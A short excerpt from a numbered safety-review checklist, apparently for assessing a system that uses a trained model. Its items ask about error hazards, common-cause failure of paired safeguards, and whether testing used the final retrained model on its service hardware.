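8. Which hazards can each kind of error cause, and how long must the error last? If the safety argument multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards, it should explain why one condition cannot defeat both.
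9. Did the testers use the version that will enter service, on its final hardware? Results from before the last retraining describe a different model.
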